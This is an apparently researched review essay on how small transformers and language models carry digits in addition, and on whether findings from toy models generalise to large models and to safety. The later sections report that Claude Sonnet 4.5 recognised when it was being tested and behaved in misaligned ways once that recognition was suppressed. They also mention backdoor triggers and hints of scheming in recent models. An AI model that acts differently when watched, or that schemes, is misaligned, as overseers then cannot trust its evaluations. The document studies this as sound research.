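Estimating size works for short numbers, but a model that writes a long answer one digit at a time has the same problem as Quirke's networks. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that language models solve it by looking only one column to the right. Quirke's first network looked two columns to the right, according to its pseudocode.

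They tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write single digits, on sums of two three-digit numbers. Each row of the table covers 100 problems and shows how often the model wrote the right hundreds digit:

| Type of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
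| Tens sum to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The models do poorly only when the tens digits sum to 9, because the carry then depends on more than one column. Quirke's pseudocode gets all five examples right.

Llama-3-8B writes three digits per token and solved these sums reliably. It answers six-digit sums in two tokens, and its accuracy on them fell sharply when the first token depended on a carry that started two columns to the right of that token. In the published version, the researchers report the same limit in models of different sizes.

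One column is too strict a limit, though. A model that ignored the units could not tell the last two types of sum apart, and its accuracies on them would add up to about 1.00. Mistral's add up to 1.48 and Gemma's to 1.67, so both models use the units to some extent.

The close match that Baeumel and colleagues report between their rule and the models' overall accuracy is also partly an accident. They predict 97.4% accuracy for the hundreds digit by treating all 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely. But ten of the 100 digit pairs total 9, which lowers the prediction to 95%, in line with the 5 points that Quirke's hackathon paper assigned to cascades. Without a worked example in the prompt, Gemma scored 97.1% and Mistral 94.6%. With one, Gemma scored 98.0% and Mistral 97.5%.

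Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, describe a mechanism closer to Quirke's division of labour. They found a few attention heads in the middle layers that control carries, each for a different carry length. They attribute failures on long sums to these heads' limited access to the whole problem.

### The carry as a continuous quantity

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this partial use of distant columns. They propose that a language model estimates a continuous "carry potential" and rounds it down, rather than sorting each column into discrete categories as Quirke and Barez do. The potential is the total of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the total of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. Its whole-number part is the true carry.

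| Sum | Carry potential into the leading digit of the answer | True carry |
|---|---|---|
| 252 + 163 | 1.1 + 0.05 = 1.15 | 1 |
| 246 + 155 | 0.9 + 0.11 = 1.01 | 1 |
| 256 + 142 | 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98 | 0 |
| 555 + 446 | 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.011 = 1.001 | 1 |
| 555 + 444 | 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 = 0.999 | 0 |

A little noise in the estimate is harmless at 1.15 but risky at 1.01, and at 1.001 it makes the carry wrong almost half the time. The team tested this on Qwen3-4B with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Errors were concentrated near whole-number potentials and rare halfway between them. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 best fit the error rates (R² = 0.80). With that much noise, a model would get the carry wrong about 42% of the time in 246 + 155 and about 0.1% of the time in 252 + 163. The standard deviation rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five.

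This can explain why Mistral and Gemma beat chance on the hard sums, since the units still shift the estimate a little. It also predicts that when the tens sum to 9, the model should be right much more often with units of 9 + 9, which put the potential at 1.08, than with units of 5 + 5, which put it at exactly 1.00. A strict one-column rule and Quirke's three categories don't predict this difference, because both treat the two cases alike.

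The researchers' evidence from inside the model is uneven. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a quantity from the model's internal state. A probe for the ordinary whole-number carry was right 96.8% of the time, while one for the continuous potential, rounded down, was right 92.1% of the time, so the results don't support the continuous version over the ordinary one. The researchers also pushed the model's final-layer state in the direction of a higher carry. The output changed from 4 to 5, and smaller pushes were enough near a boundary. But they had defined that direction by comparing states that produce a 4 with states that produce a 5, so moving along it would change the digit whether or not it represents a carry.

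Their correction experiment is more convincing. They recalculated each digit from two probes, one for the column's own total and one for the carry, which gave 86.7% accuracy. Substituting the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while substituting the true column total raised it only to 90.5%. Qwen3-4B therefore gets the column total mostly right and loses accuracy on the carry. These results support Quirke's distinction between Base Add and carrying, even if the carry itself isn't discrete.

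Wen and colleagues also examined two of Quirke's addition networks. In one that had not finished training, states formed continuous bridges between neighbouring digits, and errors again clustered near whole-number potentials. In the fully trained one, the states formed more isolated groups by digit. A network may therefore start with a graded carry and sharpen it into categories if it trains on addition for long enough. This evidence is at most suggestive, because it rests largely on two-dimensional maps of the networks' states.

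### Why would small networks learn carries when large ones don't?

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, propose a way to reconcile the small-network results with the bag of heuristics. In their view, large models never learned a systematic carry because their training data never required it. A small model does learn one when given a suitable format.

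The researchers trained six-layer transformers with 4.8 million parameters to multiply two four-digit numbers in one go. With a space between the digits, the best model got 89% of its answers completely right. Without spaces, the model got 1%. They think a space helps because it gives the model an otherwise unused position where it can prepare the next digit.

At that position they found the incoming carry, which can be as high as 30 in multiplication, arranged by size around a ring. They then copied the state at that position from a problem with a carry of 5 into one with a carry of 10. In up to 84% of cases, the model wrote the digit that the copied carry implied. The test shows that the model computes the effect of the carry and uses it, but not whether the position holds the carry alone or the column's total with the carry already added.

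The experiment supports only part of the proposed reconciliation. Both formats used training data with plenty of carries, and the model without spaces still failed, so such data were not enough. The researchers varied the format but ran the version without spaces only once. Separators can't be necessary for every kind of carry, because Quirke's networks learned to add without them, but those networks added two numbers and so never had to carry more than 1.

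Satariyan and colleagues did not test the idea on large models. It counts somewhat against the idea that a probe could read the carry from Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model without separators. A simpler explanation for much of the conflict is that Nikankin's team studied answers that fit in a single token. A model that writes 95 in one step never has to pass a carry from one output digit to the next, whatever its training data contained.

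## How was the work received, and how far do critics think small-model results generalise?

Nanda's study seems to have drawn far more attention than Quirke's. ICLR accepted the paper by Nanda and colleagues in 2023 as a spotlight, a status given to a minority of papers. It accepted Quirke and Barez's paper in 2024 as a poster, the usual format. By Nanda's count, his paper had over 100 citations in less than a year and 300,000 views on Twitter. He discounted many of the citations because authors often cite the paper just to show that the field exists. He cared more about papers that would not exist without it, and he named *A Toy Model of Universality* and *The Clock and the Pizza* among the papers that built on it.

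Researchers have used Quirke's work for more specialised purposes. Wen and colleagues, for example, contrast its discrete account of carries with their own continuous one.

### A separate study of carries

The best outside check on Quirke's account is Kruthoff's *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (2024), which appeared a few months after Quirke and Barez's paper and does not cite it. Kruthoff trained small transformers on sums of two three-digit numbers, with one token per digit and totals below 1,000. Most of these networks gave all the answer digits at once, so they did not have to write the leading digit first. Two-layer networks reached perfect accuracy but one-layer networks never did, much as Quirke found.

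In the two-layer networks, the first layer adds the digits in each column and separates totals of 10 or more from smaller ones. Totals of 9 tend to form a group of their own, which resembles Quirke's "uncertain" category. In the second layer, attention works out which columns receive a carry, and the MLP layer then adds the 1. Kruthoff tested this by ablating one part at a time. The table gives the share of answer digits that were still right, averaged over six networks:

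| Part ablated | Digits that need a carry | Hundreds and tens digits that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Second-layer MLP | 0–14% | 89–99% |
| Most important second-layer head | 100% | 31–58% |

Without the MLP layer, the wrong digits in the first column were exactly one too low, so the network had done everything except add the carry. Without the head, it added a carry to about half the columns that should not have had one.

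This is more direct evidence about an MLP layer than Quirke and Barez had. They suspected that their MLP layer had memorised a table of answers. In Kruthoff's networks, the column's own digit is mostly in place before the last MLP layer acts. The networks differ too much for one result to confirm or refute the other. Still, both studies found column sums and carries in separate parts of the network, which suggests that this division comes from the task rather than one study's set-up. The researchers all started from the school method of addition, though, and could have overlooked the same things.

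### Nanda's own assessment

Nanda has been one of the sharper critics of work like his own. About a year after the paper appeared, he reviewed the project in a comment on his original write-up with Lieberum. He was proud of it and thought its main achievement was to prove that researchers can recover an unexpected algorithm from a trained network. He found the algorithm and the explanation of grokking much less interesting. He also attributed some of the project's success to a lucky choice of problem, because other researchers already cared about grokking and a small network trained on a clean task was unusually easy to analyse.

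He thought that people overrated the work. In his view, the techniques were "super specific" to modular addition and not very useful on real models, and grokking was a misleading guide to how language models learn because it needs such particular training conditions. He also thought readers underestimated how much harder real models are to interpret, even a language model with a single layer. He considered further work on algorithmic tasks "largely played out" and doubted that another demonstration would add much. He preferred to study language models, even small ones, as stand-ins for the advanced AI that he ultimately wanted to understand.

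The comment is a judgement on a type of research that plainly includes Quirke's addition networks, though it does not mention him. Nanda made an exception for toy models that capture some property of real models that researchers care about. There is a modest case that Quirke's networks qualify, since language models face the same problem with carries in long sums. Nanda also hoped that his techniques would help to explain how language models add. They partly have, since GPT-J represents numbers with sines and cosines, though so far this has helped mainly with arithmetic.

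In 2025 Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, wrote in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that he no longer believed interpretability offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards on powerful AI. By "highly reliable" he meant roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He was just as doubtful about methods that only look at a model's behaviour, and he still wanted interpretability as one imperfect layer of protection among several.

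Nanda expressed the same view that July in an interview with Robert Wiblin of the podcast *80,000 Hours*. He had gone from seeing a small chance that the field would matter enormously to seeing a large chance that it would matter a fair amount. In his introduction, Wiblin describes the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead", which is his wording rather than Nanda's.

### From one toy model to another

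The worry about generalising covers several steps, and the evidence best supports the smallest, from one small network to another trained on a similar task. At this step, the broad method often carries over but the details do not. Quirke's accurate networks share an overall structure but assign the subtasks to different attention heads, and Kruthoff found a similar division of subtasks in a different kind of transformer. However, in modular addition, a change in attention was enough to make a network learn the Pizza algorithm instead of the Clock algorithm.

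Claims about a shared method are also easy to get wrong. Nanda co-wrote *A Toy Model of Universality*, but told Wiblin that it had needed two follow-up papers to correct its errors. He thought he believed the second follow-up but was not entirely sure. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites the same dispute as a case of researchers explaining one phenomenon in conflicting ways. Chughtai was a lead author of both this review and *A Toy Model of Universality*, and Nanda is also an author of the review.

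Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) report in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* that their maps become less detailed as the networks grow. In networks for 10 to 13 digits, the internal states for "carry" and "no carry" lie closer together, so it is harder to trace where a carry comes from. Larger networks also have more redundancy, so ablating a single part reveals less. All of these networks have roughly 10 million parameters, so the methods already become less informative at sizes far below that of a large model.

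A network may even fail to generalise as its supposed algorithm would. When Kruthoff trained networks on three-digit sums and tested them on six-digit ones, they got only 10–15% right. Adding 100 six-digit sums to the training data brought accuracy close to perfect. The networks trained without those sums had the parts of a carrying method, but only for the lengths they were trained on.

### From toy models to language models

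Quirke and colleagues point out that frontier models add with different, hybrid circuits, citing Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and write that "we make no transfer claim". They also conclude that larger models "could in principle adopt the same mechanisms" with the right training and data. That conclusion is compatible with making no transfer claim, but no experiment in the paper tests it.

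Kruthoff looked for the small networks' method in three 7-billion-parameter language models. Llemma, a model trained for mathematics, got 87% of 1,000 four-digit sums right, but 30% with two attention heads ablated. Those heads bring together the digits of each column, as the heads in the small networks do. Llemma's internal states also grouped sums first by whether a column reached 10 and later by whether it needed a carry.

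Kruthoff calls this "suggestive evidence", which seems right. Any method that adds digit by digit has to bring the matching digits together, so the heads provide little evidence about carrying. The grouping is more specific evidence, but it is only a correlation, because Kruthoff did not alter those states to see whether the answer changed. Overall, small networks have helped researchers decide what to look for in large ones, but have been a poor basis for predicting what they will find.

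Small networks might also be odd in ways unrelated to arithmetic. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) include a note on tiny networks that recognise handwritten digits. The company's researchers had expected these networks to be easier to interpret than language models, but they proved harder than expected, and the team moved on to language models directly. One possible reason was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Another, which the researchers mentioned in brackets, was that small models are "just pathological in some way" and lack crisp abstractions.

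This remark gives critics only limited support, because Anthropic asked readers to treat the notes like thoughts shared at a lab meeting, and the networks in question classified images. Nanda's and Quirke's networks do seem to have fairly clear-cut parts. Still, the episode undermines the assumption that networks get steadily harder to understand as they get larger, so that a researcher can start with the smallest and work up.

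### From arithmetic to safety

The hardest generalisation is from addition to behaviour such as deception. People know in advance the right answer to a sum and roughly what a network must compute to get it, but nobody can specify deception in comparable detail. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a focus on small toy models, with Nanda's as their example, may encourage methods that "fail to generalize to more safety-relevant real-world settings". They apply the warning equally to studies of selected subtasks in larger models, which would include much of the work on addition in GPT-J and Llama, so using a larger model does not by itself answer the objection.

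Nanda's team at Google DeepMind changed direction partly for this reason. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from late 2025, they wrote that they were disappointed by progress towards complete reverse engineering. They also wrote that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviour that now matters, which involves large models, long chains of reasoning and complex environments. They now start from a problem relevant to safety and measure progress on a concrete task.

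Their leading example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, but it had also become better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers found a direction in the model's internal state that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it. Misaligned behaviour then appeared at a rate of about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and knew very little about the circuit behind it.

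This example counts against the hope of reaching safety by fully explaining ever larger circuits, because partial understanding was enough. It is only one case, however, and the DeepMind team does not want ambitious reverse engineering to stop. They call it one bet among several and want to judge it by what it achieves on real tasks rather than by how closely an explanation approximates a network. By that standard, neither addition study has yet contributed much directly to safety.

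### What the small networks are good for

A defender of toy models can accept most of this and still argue that researchers need somewhere to test their methods. Quirke and colleagues offer their networks for this purpose. Sharkey and colleagues also see a use for "model organisms", networks that researchers would study intensively, as biologists study fruit flies and mice. The ideal model organism would be public, cheap, reproducible, available in several versions trained from different random starts, and representative of other systems. Quirke's networks do well on every criterion except the last, and most take less than an hour to train on a single graphics processor.

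However, researchers can know the right answer to every sum without knowing how a network computes it. The network may use an algorithm that nobody has thought of, as Nanda's did. Quirke's networks were trained, so they don't come with a known explanation to check a method's findings against. For a stricter test, researchers can set a network's weights by hand or compile a known program into them, so that they know exactly what the method ought to find.

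Small-model studies can still expose mistakes in method, as when Quirke's team found that ablating one part at a time had missed the heads that deliver borrows. Google DeepMind's team lists a related obstacle in language models, self-repair, in which other parts compensate for a part that researchers have damaged. Such lessons about method seem more likely than the carry algorithm itself to apply to large models.

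There is also some evidence that the tools can be used on other tasks. According to Quirke and colleagues, TinySQL (2025), a dataset for studying how models turn plain-language requests into database queries, reused parts of their framework for describing and testing subtasks. Quirke and Neo co-authored TinySQL, so this reuse doesn't show that other researchers have adopted the tools.

### Small copies of large models

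Quirke and three colleagues at the AI company Martian have also proposed a different kind of small model, in a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted in 2025. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) argues that any lab releasing a frontier model should have to publish a small relative of it. The lab would train this analog on the same data as the large model, then train it to imitate the large model's outputs (distillation). The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters as the large model, and the lab would have to release the analog's weights one to three months after deploying the large model.

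This would answer part of the objection. An analog is trained on the same text as its parent, so it should have much more in common with the parent than a network trained only on sums would. The idea also fits Nanda's view that even small language models are decent stand-ins for larger ones.

There is too little evidence that findings would carry over to support the proposal. Upadhyay and colleagues rely mainly on two studies of steering vectors, directions that researchers add to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. In one, a vector from a 0.5-billion-parameter model cut the rate at which a planted backdoor's trigger worked in a 3-billion-parameter model from about 100% to under 5%. The other moved vectors from a 1-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one. The larger models were six and eight times the size of the smaller ones, whereas an analog would be 20 to 200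 times smaller than its parent.

The studies also transfer a way of changing behaviour rather than an explanation of how a model computes something. The researchers had to fit a mapping between the two models using internal data from both. Outsiders would have access only to the analog, so the lab would have to fit the mapping itself.

The cost estimate also looks optimistic. Upadhyay and colleagues put an analog with 8 billion parameters at $92,759, or about 0.1% of a frontier training budget. But they acknowledge that scaling laws suggest cost rises in proportion to a model's size when the amount of data is fixed. On that basis, an analog would take roughly 0.5% to 5% of the original's training computation. They expect savings from shared infrastructure and data preparation, but these would not reduce the computation much. A regulator might reasonably require even 5%, though that is 50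 times their estimate.

The paper is inconsistent about how much is known. It describes transfer from small models to large ones as reliable when arguing for the policy, but its discussion of risks calls the research "nascent" and says some behaviour may exist only at frontier scale. This caveat matters most for safety, because the DeepMind team changed direction partly in response to hints of scheming and awareness of being tested that appear in recent models but did not in earlier, weaker ones. An analog might also be too weak to show them.
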